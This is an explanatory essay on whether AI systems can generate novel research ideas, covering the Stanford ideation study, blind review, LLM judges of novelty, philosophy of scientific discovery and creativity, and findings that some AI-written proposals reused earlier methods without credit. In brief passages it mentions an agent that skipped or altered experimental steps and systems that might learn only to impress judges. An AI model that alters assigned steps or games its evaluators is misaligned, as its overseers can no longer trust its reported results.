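# Whether AI systems can do the creative parts of scientific research, and what a test of research ideation would have to measure

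## The claim that having research ideas is a litmus test

Research ideation means finding a problem worth studying and proposing a way to attack it. Execution means turning the idea into results by building it, running experiments and analysing them. Computer scientists are trying to get AI systems to do both. In its introduction, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a paper from Stanford University, calls ideation "a litmus test for the possibility of autonomous research agents", meaning agents "that create their own ideas". It also gives a simpler reason for studying ideation, which is that it is the first step of research.

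At the time, nobody had shown that an AI system could produce ideas at an expert's level. *SciMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system that revised its ideas until they differed enough from earlier papers, and reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, tended to produce ideas with "overall low technical depth and novelty". *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, August 2024) presented a program that went from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper for less than $15. The program scored its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility, and an automated reviewer built by the same team graded the papers, so there was little independent evidence that the ideas were any good. Among the Stanford authors, Yang and Hashimoto expected to find no difference between human and AI ideas, while Si expected the AI to do better. Reviewers ended up rating the AI's ideas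 as more novel.

Execution has advanced quickly since then. *AgentIdeaBench*, a test of ideation from September 2026, notes that agents now run long experiments and optimise algorithms well, but it still calls ideation a "critical but underdeveloped foundation" of automated science. OpenAI seems to divide the work similarly. According to its report *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's automated "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's coding agents write, though this is weak evidence on its own, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it. Still, a good test of ideation is probably worth more now than in 2024, when the Stanford team's own agent for carrying out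 ideas often skipped or altered steps of the experiments.

### One project, step by step

A small machine-learning project shows where ideation and execution can be separated, and where they are hard to tell apart. Language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, which they do repeatedly to write answers, essays and computer code. They also produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce these by having a model check its own answers. Their method relies on the fact that a model sometimes answers a direct question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a list. In their example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answers Chicago when asked directly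 where she was born.

| Step | In this project | Part of research |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Language models produce plausible falsehoods | Ideation |
| See what exists | Other remedies change the training, change how the model generates text, or add outside tools | Ideation |
| Propose an attack | The model drafts an answer, writes questions that check the draft, answers them, and revises | Ideation |
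| Plan the experiments | Pick test questions, models and a measure of success | Ideation |
| Build | Write the instructions and worked examples for each step | Execution |
| Run | Put the test questions to a model with and without the method | Execution |
| Analyse | Count right and wrong answers and look for the cause of the difference | Execution |

One test had 56 questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city. With the best version of the method, the share of names that were correct rose from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, so the model became more accurate partly by listing fewer names.

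The line between ideation and execution starts to blur with the phrase "best version". In the simplest version, the model writes its checking questions and answers them in one go, with the draft still in view. A model that can see its earlier mistake tends to repeat it, so Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried hiding the draft while the model answered the questions. For biographies, they added a separate step that compares the answers with the draft. On their measure of factual accuracy for biographies, the ordinary model scored 55.9, the simplest version 60.8 and the most refined version 71.4, so about two thirds of the gain came from the refinements. It is unclear whether these count as ideation or execution, because they are ideas about method, but researchers often have such ideas only after watching a first attempt go wrong.

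Definitions also differ on where ideation begins. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system for generating proposals, takes as given both the problem and a challenge that current solutions fail to meet, so the system only has to propose a way of meeting that challenge. OpenAI classifies its agents' work using a scheme that the research group Epoch AI developed. The scheme has separate phases for deciding what to work on and designing the research, followed by building, running, analysing and communicating. Ideation in the full sense covers the first two phases.

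### Agents, proposals and reviewers

A language model on its own responds to text someone gives it. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a computer's command line, and take several steps towards a goal. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, rather than a person, picks the next action within at least one stage of research. An agent that only generates ideas qualifies. So does a system like *FARS* (2026), which goes from ideation to a written paper with no user input along the way. Its ideation stage uses four agents, one of which argues against candidate directions so that weak ones drop out early. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 21 involved a person at some point, often to supply the topic or some starting code.

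To compare ideas, someone has to write them down as proposals, which are usually a page or two long. Si and colleagues borrowed from grant application guidelines and required a title, a problem statement, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, worked test cases, and a fallback plan in case the method failed. They gave the human writers and the AI agent the same sample to follow, the chain-of-verification project rewritten as a proposal. Its writers knew how the project had turned out, so the sample already includes the trick of hiding the draft from the model and is tidier than most real proposals.

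In blind review, experts score proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. Writing style could reveal the source, so the Stanford team had a language model put every proposal into the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than chance. Reviewers gave scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness and excitement, and an overall score on which 6 meant marginally good enough for a major AI conference. Feasibility meant whether a typical doctoral student could carry out the project in one to two months.

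Because expert time is expensive, many researchers instead use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or ranks the ideas. How well this works depends heavily on the material. The automated reviewer that Lu and colleagues built was about as accurate as human reviewers at predicting which finished papers a conference had accepted (65% against 66%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%). When the Stanford team used the same reviewer to tell highly rated proposals from poorly rated ones, it scored 43.3%, and their best LLM judge scored 53.3%. Human reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time on a similar measure, so the judges were being tested against inconsistent ratings. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cautions that LLM judges vary a lot between tasks and need checking against human ratings.

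### What a litmus test is

Litmus is a dye that turns red in acid and blue in alkaline liquid. Litmus paper is cheap, and anyone can read its colour. Chemists know that the colour tracks acidity because they can also measure acidity in other ways. In ordinary speech, a litmus test is any single indicator that people use to settle a larger question, as when voters judge a candidate by one answer.

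Blind review of proposals is expensive, but carrying out the ideas costs far more. At the rates the Stanford team paid, 49 human ideas and 298 reviews cost about $27,000 in fees and bonuses, and the whole evaluation took a year. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each turning one idea into a short paper. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus each, that comes to roughly $114,000 before anyone had reviewed the results. A reliable assessment at the proposal stage would save most of that money.

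The comparison with litmus leaves open how closely ideation and autonomous research go together. The ability to generate research ideas could be necessary for autonomous research, sufficient to guarantee it, or only evidence for it. An observation is evidence for autonomous research if it is more likely when such research is possible than when it is not, and the difference can be large or small. With blue litmus paper, turning red is nearly both necessary and sufficient for acidity, since the paper reliably turns red in acid and stays blue otherwise. The remark that ideation is the first step of research supports only a necessary condition, since many people take the first step without finishing.

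### The argument in four premises

Si and colleagues did not spell out an argument for their sentence, and they described their study as a preliminary evaluation. A reconstruction needs something like these premises, with the last one in its most modest form:

1. An autonomous researcher must produce its own ideas.
2. Ideas can be assessed apart from their execution.
3. Expert scores of proposals measure the quality of ideas.
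4. Matching experts on such scores is evidence that autonomous research is possible.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition if "autonomous" means what it meant in the 2024 sentence. A system that waits for someone else's idea is an assistant, though perhaps a very capable one, which is roughly how OpenAI describes its research intern. The premise would be false if research could go on without anything much like an idea in this sense. Ding and colleagues describe older programs that automatically searched through possible designs for machine-learning models, using a score to compare them, and a materials-science system from 2020 in which each physical measurement determined the next experiment. Neither required anyone to write a motivation for each step. The words "its own" are also imprecise. *FARS* starts from nine suggested topics, though it can explore beyond them, and the agent in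 the Stanford study worked on seven topics chosen by the researchers.

Scientists act on premise 2 all the time. Funders award grants to projects that nobody has begun, and supervisors talk students out of bad ones. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an idea's novelty, its feasibility and the expected importance of its contribution. People can form a view on all three before any results exist, although they can't yet check whether the idea is correct. The premise would be false if an idea's worth came mostly from choices people make while carrying it out, as the refinements in the biography test might suggest. In an extreme case from the 2025 follow-up, one participant received an idea so vague that they had to fill in the method with their own ideas. Si and colleagues dropped the project because its results would have reflected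 the participant's thinking as much as the original idea.

Premise 3 concerns whether reviewers' scores measure the quality of an idea. Even if that quality can be assessed in advance, the scores might not capture it. Test designers call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Experts are the obvious people to ask, since they already decide much of what gets published and funded, and the Stanford reviewers took some care. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not novel. But an idea can sound new to a panel without being new, so Ding and colleagues distinguish novelty-as-judged from novelty-as-valid. Scores for expected effectiveness and excitement are also partly forecasts of how a project would turn out. If those forecasts had little to do with what happens once someone does the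 work, premise 3 would be false for at least those scores. The Stanford team ran the follow-up to test this, and the AI ideas' scores fell more after execution than the human ideas' scores did.

If the first three premises hold and an AI system matches the experts, premise 4 adds only that autonomous research is more likely to be possible. The argument for it is that ideation seemed to be one of the more creative and difficult parts of research, so a system that can do it removes a good reason for doubt. The premise would be false if a system could achieve the same scores just as easily when autonomous research was impossible. For example, the system might have learned from thousands of papers what a promising proposal looks like, without being able to tell which promising proposals will work. The comparison could also be uneven. Zhang and colleagues point out that the AI side of the 2024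 comparison used extensive sampling and retrieval of papers, while each human contributed one idea. Or the main obstacle to autonomous research could be something other than ideation, such as deciding whether a result is real. Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations into five levels by the strength of the claim they can support, from surface plausibility up to scientific contribution. Matching experts under blind review belongs on the fourth level, which covers performance relative to human judgments or practical benefit. Premise 4 uses this evidence to support a claim closer to the fifth level, which they treat as a direction for future evaluations.

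## What philosophers and psychologists mean by creativity in science

Ideation appeals to people as a test partly because it looks like the creative part of research. Philosophers have long distinguished between having an idea and showing that it is right. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach named these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Aufrecht explains in *Values in Science* (2010) that the terms separate how a theory actually developed from its rational reconstruction, roughly an orderly version of the reasoning that others can check.

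For example, the chemist August Kekulé reportedly thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream belongs to the context of discovery, while the chemical evidence that benzene is a ring belongs to the context of justification. That evidence would be just as good if he had got the idea some other way.

### Is there a logic of having ideas?

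Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, argues that where ideas come from is outside the scope of logic. Logic deals with whether a statement is justified, is testable or contradicts other statements, and nobody can ask these questions until someone has put the statement forward. How it occurred to that person is a question of fact, which Popper leaves to psychologists.

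Popper also held that "there is no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas", because every discovery contains an "irrational element" or creative intuition. If he is right, this seems to be a problem for automating ideation, since a program presumably has to follow some method. But he points out that his main argument, that an idea's origin has no bearing on its merits, doesn't depend on this claim. If that argument holds, it doesn't matter whether a machine came up with the idea.

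Popper's account of testing also gives some support to the premise that people can assess ideas before carrying them out. Scientists can check whether a theory's consequences contradict one another, whether evidence could count against it, and whether it would improve on existing theories if it survived testing. They can make all these checks on a written proposal. They then derive predictions and compare them with experiments, though for Popper even a theory that passes could fail a later test.

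The sharp division between having and testing ideas leaves out some of the work in between. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell divided discovery into three parts, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. The first is a "happy thought" whose origin nobody can trace. In the second, the scientist alternates between clarifying the thought and using it to bind the known facts together. In the third, the scientist verifies the result. The refinements in the chain-of-verification project seem to belong in the second part.

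Norwood Russell Hanson, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, thought that the step from facts to a hypothesis did have a logic of its own, called abduction. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* gives the pattern as follows:

1. Someone encounters surprising phenomena.
2. The phenomena would not be surprising if a hypothesis of a certain type were true.
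3. So there is good reason to develop a hypothesis of that type.

Hanson's main example was Johannes Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse, but historians and philosophers now widely reject Hanson's account of how Kepler got there. The pattern itself also has two problems. Many hypotheses would explain any given set of facts, so explaining them is not enough to make a hypothesis worth developing. The hypothesis also appears in step 2 without any account of how someone thought of it, and this problem seems to me hard to avoid.

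 Hanson's pattern is a better description of how scientists decide which hypotheses deserve more work.

Reviewers of proposals make a similar decision. Some later philosophers distinguish weak evaluation, which gives reasons to take a hypothesis seriously, from strong evaluation, which gives reasons to accept it as at least approximately true. A good score for a proposal is a weak evaluation in this sense.

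### BACON and Kepler's third law

Herbert Simon, who worked on both psychology and AI, disagreed with Popper more directly. He argues in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that if scientists are problem solvers, scientific discovery doesn't need a separate theory. On this view, discovery is a search through a space of possibilities. In chess, the space contains every arrangement of the pieces, and moves lead from one arrangement to another. Players can't try every arrangement, so they rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that save time without guaranteeing a solution. Simon and his colleagues thought that scientists search for hypotheses in much the same way. They agreed with Popper that no procedure is sure to produce the right idea, but thought some procedures were better than others and that a computer could follow them.

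Pat Langley's program BACON was their best-known example. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (1979) reports that one version used a few simple heuristics to rediscover forms of the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law, among others. Kepler's law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to go round once. In its simplest form, the program follows three rules:

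- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one rises as the other falls, multiply them.
- If a quantity stays nearly constant, report it as a law.

The table shows the route for three planets, with distances in multiples of the Earth's distance and periods in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
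| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program divides them to get D/P. This falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those to get D³/P². The three values of D³/P² differ by less than 0.2%, so the program reports that it is constant. This means the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance, which is Kepler's third law.

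The obvious objection is that people had already done much of the work. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that a program like BACON can't decide which data are relevant, which quantities to relate or what form of law to look for. BACON received two columns of numbers that were known to have a simple relationship, so it didn't have to consider the planets' brightness or colour, or establish whether there was a law to find.

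An experiment with people makes this objection look stronger. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the same kind of data without being told what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to BACON's. Their use of these heuristics is decent evidence that Simon was right about how people search for a formula. But since four of the 14 found the law from unlabelled numbers, the search was probably not the hardest part of Kepler's achievement.

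Simon's own group also found uses for more background knowledge. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon describe how to find Black's law, which concerns heat, using the idea of conservation and the distinction between extensive and intensive quantities. Mass is extensive because two masses add up when combined, while temperature is intensive. These ideas make the search easier, but somebody has to supply them.

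Carl Hempel made the related objection that a computer can't devise new concepts and is limited to those in its programming language. BACON did define new terms, such as D³/P², but only by combining quantities it already had. Later programs contributed to new, refereed results in astrophysics, cancer research and ecology, so the objection that computers only rediscover known results is out of date. These successes don't settle whether people still have to frame the problem.

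### Finding problems, and what counts as creative

BACON skipped what psychologists call problem finding, or working out what problem to solve. From the 1960s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi argued that much creative work lies in this step. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld made a similar claim about physics in 1938: "The formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) agrees that problem finding matters but does not treat it as a separate mental operation. Choosing a problem from a list is a way of evaluating ideas, and coming up with a new problem is a way of generating them. Either way, a test that supplies the problem leaves out part of ideation.

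Most psychologists who define creativity say that a creative product must be both new and valuable. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who reviewed the history of this "standard definition" in 2012, call the two conditions originality and effectiveness. Originality alone isn't enough, since a random string of letters can be original. The Stanford reviewers' scores for novelty and expected effectiveness correspond roughly to these two conditions.

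Some philosophers reject the second condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose, and argue that it could still be creative. Similarly, if an ingenious scientific hypothesis turns out to be false, it seems odd to say that it stopped being creative when the results came in. But a laboratory deciding what to work on cares about effectiveness, whether or not it is part of the meaning of "creative".

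The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how the new idea arises:

- **Combinational** creativity puts familiar ideas together in a new way, as when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds new possibilities within an existing "conceptual space", a set of basic elements and rules for combining them. A new chess move is an example.
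- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules, making possible ideas that the old space excluded. Nikolai Lobachevsky helped to develop non-Euclidean geometry by dropping one of Euclid's axioms, and Kekulé dropped the assumption that molecules must form open chains.

BACON's search was exploratory, since every formula it could reach was a combination of the quantities it had started with. Hempel in effect doubted that computers can do anything transformational. That doubt is hard to test, because whether a discovery counts as transformational depends on how someone defines the space of possible ideas. Kekulé broke a rule of chemistry as chemists then understood it, but he was also exploring the ways atoms might join together. Anyone testing for transformational creativity would need to state the old rules beforehand.

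Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creative, for "psychological") from ideas that are new in history (H-creative). Isaac Newton's invention of calculus was creative even though Gottfried Leibniz also invented it, because neither copied it from the other. Journal editors want H-creative ideas. But P-creativity may be better evidence of ability, since a system that reinvents a published method without having encountered it has done something impressive, even if the result is useless to science. However, it is often hard to know what a language model has encountered.

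### Arguments that a machine's product can't be creative

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Her remark suggests an argument like this:

1. A creative product must originate with whoever or whatever made it.
2. A computer does only what its programmers tell it to do.
3. If a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, its products originate with them.
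4. So a computer's products are not its own creations.

Most replies attack premise 2. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from 28.4 million moves in human games and then played about 100 million games against earlier versions of itself. Its programmers wrote the learning procedure but did not choose its moves, some of which surprised experts. Marta Halina argues that AlphaGo's search, which simulates moves beyond those its training recommends, works somewhat like imagination. A defender of Lovelace could answer that the moves still follow from the program and its training, but human ideas also follow from people's brains and experiences, so by that standard they might not be original either.

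A result can surprise the programmers without being valuable. In 1994, Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design virtual creatures that could walk, scoring them by their average speed over ten seconds. Without being programmed to, some of the best scorers evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, which briefly made them fast but was no use for walking.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test. They were unhappy with the Turing test, which a computer passes if a questioner can't tell it from a person, because it encouraged programmers to build systems that trick people. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to produce something its designers can't explain, and the product can't be the result of a hardware fault. The argument is that if the designers can explain how their design led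 to the product, they deserve the credit, so only an unexplained product could be the machine's own.

The Lovelace Test is poorly suited to large neural networks. Nobody can trace in full how such a network arrives at a particular sentence, so if the test demands a full explanation, even dull sentences could pass. If a general explanation in terms of training is enough, perhaps no system could ever pass. In either case the result depends more on what the designers know than on what the machine can do. Stavrovsky (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity*, objects instead that the test and a later version of it look only at behaviour and so can't prove that a machine thinks.

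Another argument concerns agency. Helliwell (2024), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, sets it out and questions whether it is as straightforward as it seems. Its steps are roughly:

1. Creativity requires agency.
2. Agency is the capacity for intentional action.
3. Intentional action requires mental states.
4. AI systems have no mental states.
5. So AI systems can't be creative.

Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that nothing counts as creative unless the right kind of process produced it. The case for this view rests on examples such as snowflakes and sand dunes, which can be new and beautiful without being creative. Someone who admires a striking arrangement of stones on a beach and then learns that waves made it may still like the pattern but will probably stop calling it creative. However, psychologists who use the standard definition usually don't mention agency, and Boden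 has been willing to call biological evolution creative.

One can also accept premise 1 and reject premise 2 by allowing a weaker kind of agency that involves pursuing goals and choosing between options. Today's research agents do something like this, although engineers calling them "agents" doesn't settle whether they are agents in the philosophical sense. Premise 4 depends on what mental states are, which philosophers disagree about.

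A similar argument, based on understanding rather than agency, holds that creating something requires understanding the materials, and that computers only manipulate symbols without knowing what they mean, as John Searle argued in 1980. One could doubt Searle's claim about computers, or doubt that understanding has to be present when an idea first appears. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people generate ideas partly blindly, without knowing which will be useful, and then use their knowledge to select the good ones. If he is right, understanding may matter mainly for selection. A system with no understanding at all would still fall short, but Campbell's proposal suggests that random or mechanical steps are compatible with creativity.

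### What a test can reach

These arguments are mostly about whether the process counts as creative, not whether its output is scientifically useful. A drug found by random search can still cure an infection, and the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are correct whether or not the systems understood them. The usefulness of the output matters more for the claim that AI could do research autonomously, because an autonomous researcher needs good ideas of its own but doesn't obviously need to be conscious or to care about the answer.

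A test can assess the system's output. Experts can read a proposal, look for earlier work and see what happens when someone carries the proposal out, but none of this would show whether the system had intentions or understood what it wrote. Blind review, like the Turing test, can also reward a system that has only learned to impress the judges.

Testers can still learn some facts about the process, and these affect what a good output shows about the system. They can record what information the system received, how many ideas it produced and who picked the best one. They can also run it again to see whether a success was luck. BACON, for example, produced a correct law of planetary motion, but anyone judging the program's ability would also want to know who chose the two columns of numbers it was given.

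## What makes a research idea new

A research idea can be new in at least four senses. It may be new to whoever had it, which is Boden's P-creativity. Kepler's third law was new in this sense to the program BACON, which rediscovered it about 360 years after Kepler. An idea may also be absent from the literature, so that a thorough search would find no prior art, the usual term for earlier work that already contains all or part of an idea. It may be something experts didn't expect. Or it may be structurally unlike existing work, with at least one component that no earlier method has. Patent law has separate requirements for two of these: an invention must be absent from the prior art, and it must be non-obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field.

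An AI-written proposal from the Stanford study shows how the four can differ. Si and colleagues published it as "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It describes a way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answer to a multi-step reasoning problem. The model solves the problem several times, and a program builds a network in which each point is an attempted solution and lines join solutions that support one another. The program then calculates a score from features of the network, such as how well connected it is, and converts that score into a level of confidence. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) traced the idea to an earlier paper.

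| Sense of "new" | What someone has to check | Semantic resonance |
|---|---|---|
| New to its author | What the model had encountered | Unclear, since the earlier paper may have been in its training data |
| Absent from the literature | Earlier publications | No, according to Gupta and Pruthi |
| Unexpected to experts | What people in the field would have predicted | Depends on whether the expert knows the earlier paper |
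| Structurally unlike existing work | Whether any component is new | Probably not, since sampling several answers and measuring networks are both familiar techniques |

The name "resonance" probably makes the proposal look newer than it is. It is an unusual word for agreement between answers, so a reviewer who searched for it might miss a paper that uses plainer terms.

An idea can also be absent from the literature without surprising anyone. If someone runs a well-known method on test questions that nobody has tried it on, the experiment is new, but most experts could roughly guess the result. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, count a combination of known elements as novel if nobody has combined them before. Such a combination can still be surprising, because people sometimes don't expect it to work.

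### Searching for the source

Absence from the literature is hard to establish, because a search that finds nothing may just have been a poor search. Reviewers who score novelty usually decide for themselves how hard to look. Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to look specifically for similarities between AI-written research documents and existing work. The 50 documents came from systems of 2024, including the Stanford team's agent and *The AI Scientist*. The experts used a scale on which a high score is bad:

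| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method corresponds one-to-one with the method of one or two earlier papers |
| 4 | A large part of the method comes from two or three earlier papers, without credit |
| 3 | The method is fairly similar to earlier work, but no small set of papers accounts for it |
| 2 | The method slightly resembles earlier work and is mostly new |
| 1 | The method is completely new |

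Gupta and Pruthi treated scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and checked these scores with the source papers' authors, who confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Another six documents had scores of 4 or 5 but were not confirmed, and including them would bring the total to 36%. Only a small fraction of the documents seemed completely new.

The systems that produced the documents had their own checks for overlap with earlier work, but these missed the copying. Ordinary plagiarism software detects shared wording, so it is little help when a model rewords someone else's method. Gupta and Pruthi also tested detectors on proposals they had generated by plagiarising existing papers, and found the detectors inadequate.

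The 24% figure is uncertain for several reasons. With only 50 documents, sampling error gives a range of about 14% to 37%. The experts knew they were looking for copying, so they may have read too much into ordinary resemblances. They also chose three of the five proposals they were offered, and may have favoured ones that reminded them of a paper they knew. The researchers who wrote the source papers were well placed to recognise their own methods, but they also had some incentive to say that a machine had copied them. But the experts may also have missed some copies, because a small group can't know every relevant paper. The systems are two years old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

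The biggest gap is that nobody gave the same experts a matching set of human proposals. The *AI Scientist* team replied that many of the uncited overlaps were the kind of omission human authors often make. If the same search had found that 20% of human proposals were copies, the result would reflect research in general more than AI, whereas a rate of 2% would make the result much worse for the AI systems.

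Peer reviews give some indirect evidence about how often people's ideas are new. Schopf and Färber collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 editions of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and converted the reviewers' novelty ratings to a scale from 1 to 5. Of these ideas, 5% scored 1, meaning that every aspect already existed, and 22% scored 2, meaning that the idea was only a minor variation on existing work. Reviewers therefore saw little that was new in 27% of the ideas, even though they had not been instructed to look for copies.

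That figure isn't directly comparable with the 24%, because a minor variation that cites its source is not plagiarism. I'd guess that the search would find fewer one-to-one copies among human proposals, since researchers tend to know the papers closest to their own ideas, but would still find a fair number that borrow heavily from two or three papers.

### Counting unusual combinations

Having experts trace each idea by hand is slow. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, offers measures that a computer can apply to millions of papers. One of the best known comes from Uzzi, Mukerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*. Their measure treats a paper's reference list as a record of what the paper combines. A chapter in *Knowledge and Networks*, edited by Glückler, Lazega and Hammer, explains the procedure:

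1. Take every pair of references in a paper's bibliography and note the two journals they appeared in.
2. Do this for all the papers published that year, and count how often each pair of journals occurs.
3. Compare the count with the counts in randomised versions of the citation data.

For journals i and j, the result is a z-score:

z(i, j) = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the random counts

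Suppose two journals occur together 40 times in a year, while the randomised data give an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The z-score is (40 − 100) / 20 = −3, so the pair is rarer than chance would predict. Each paper has many pairs, each with its own z-score. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to measure how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th percentile to measure its more unusual combinations.

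Most papers were very conventional. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median z-score above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. About 41% had a 10th percentile below zero, meaning that at least some of their combinations were unusual. Across 17.9 million papers, those that were highly conventional overall but had a few unusual combinations were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. This seems to count against maximising novelty, although citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value.

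The measure's weakness is that it is based on journals rather than ideas. It would rate a pair of papers from the same journal as ordinary even if nobody had thought of combining their methods. An author could also make a dull paper look unusual by citing a few papers from a distant field. If semantic resonance had come with a reference list that left out its source, the z-scores would not have shown that the method already existed. Schopf and Färber make the related criticism that measures based on co-occurrence miss paraphrased or equivalent ideas. Many proposals also have too few references for the calculation to mean much.

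### Language models as judges of novelty

An LLM judge can at least read the idea. Schopf and Färber turned their ICLR data into a test called RINoBench, which gives a model a summary of an idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers. The model grades the idea's novelty from 1 to 5 and explains the grade. Their main measure, macro-F1, combines how often the model is right when it gives a particular grade with the share of ideas deserving that grade that receive it. It averages the results for the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 100.

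GPT-5, the best of seven models, scored 17.2, while choosing grades at random would score about 18.5 given the mix of grades in the test. Its average error of 0.93 grades was smaller than random guessing would produce, but always answering 3 would have given an error of 0.86. No model correctly identified any idea with a grade of 1. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, which implies that an idea has something new about it.

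The models' explanations were much better than their grades. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Someone who reads a sensible explanation will probably believe the grade that comes with it, so the models look more trustworthy as judges than they are. But the models were at a disadvantage, because they saw only a summary written by another model, while the reviewers had read whole papers, including the results.

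Newer models did no better on the main measure. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) tested six more, including GPT-5.4, and the best score was 17.1, from Claude Opus 4.5. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from a model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. With openly available models, this raised the score to as much as 25.2. They conclude that models often contain more information about an idea's novelty than their grades reflect. That may be right, but the classifier learned from 1,104 graded examples, so part of the gain could come from learning how ICLR reviewers use the scale. Fine-tuning the models on the data helped less, which is some evidence for the researchers' interpretation.

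RINoBench compares models with ratings that reviewers had already given. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had people and models judge the same research questions, which come before any proposed method. Language models reconstructed the questions pursued in published computer-science papers. GPT-5.5 read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of its own. In 50 cases, two experts decided whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious, without knowing which was which. Two LLM judges made the same comparison.

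| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts and the models came to opposite conclusions about which side had the less obvious questions. An expert and a model gave the same verdict in only 22% to 40% of cases, depending on the pairing. The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but because both usually preferred the authors' question, they would have agreed in about 49% even if their choices in individual cases had been unrelated. The experiment gives decent evidence that the experts and the models differ in their overall preference, but the experts' verdict on any single question is not very reliable.

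The human questions also had an advantage. They came from papers in the top tenth of their subfields by citations, and the models that reconstructed them had access to what the authors did next. GPT-5.5 may be worse than researchers who write successful papers and still be as good as a typical researcher. The advantage doesn't justify the LLM judges' preference for GPT-5.5's questions, because it favored the human ones.

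The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow. They were framed as gaps in the literature but stayed too close to a particular background paper. Text similarity doesn't detect this problem, since the authors' questions were slightly closer to the background papers than GPT-5.5's were. An LLM judge could detect it when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked about it directly. Gemini rated how closely each question was tied to its sources on a scale from 0 to 3. The authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35, even though GPT-5.5's average included only the least source-bound question from each set of five.

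The wording of the request can matter even more. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) paired ideas from highly rated ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had praised for originality with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. They assumed that the human idea in each pair was more novel. As a check, a computer science professor judged 30 pairs, mostly ones the strongest LLM judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

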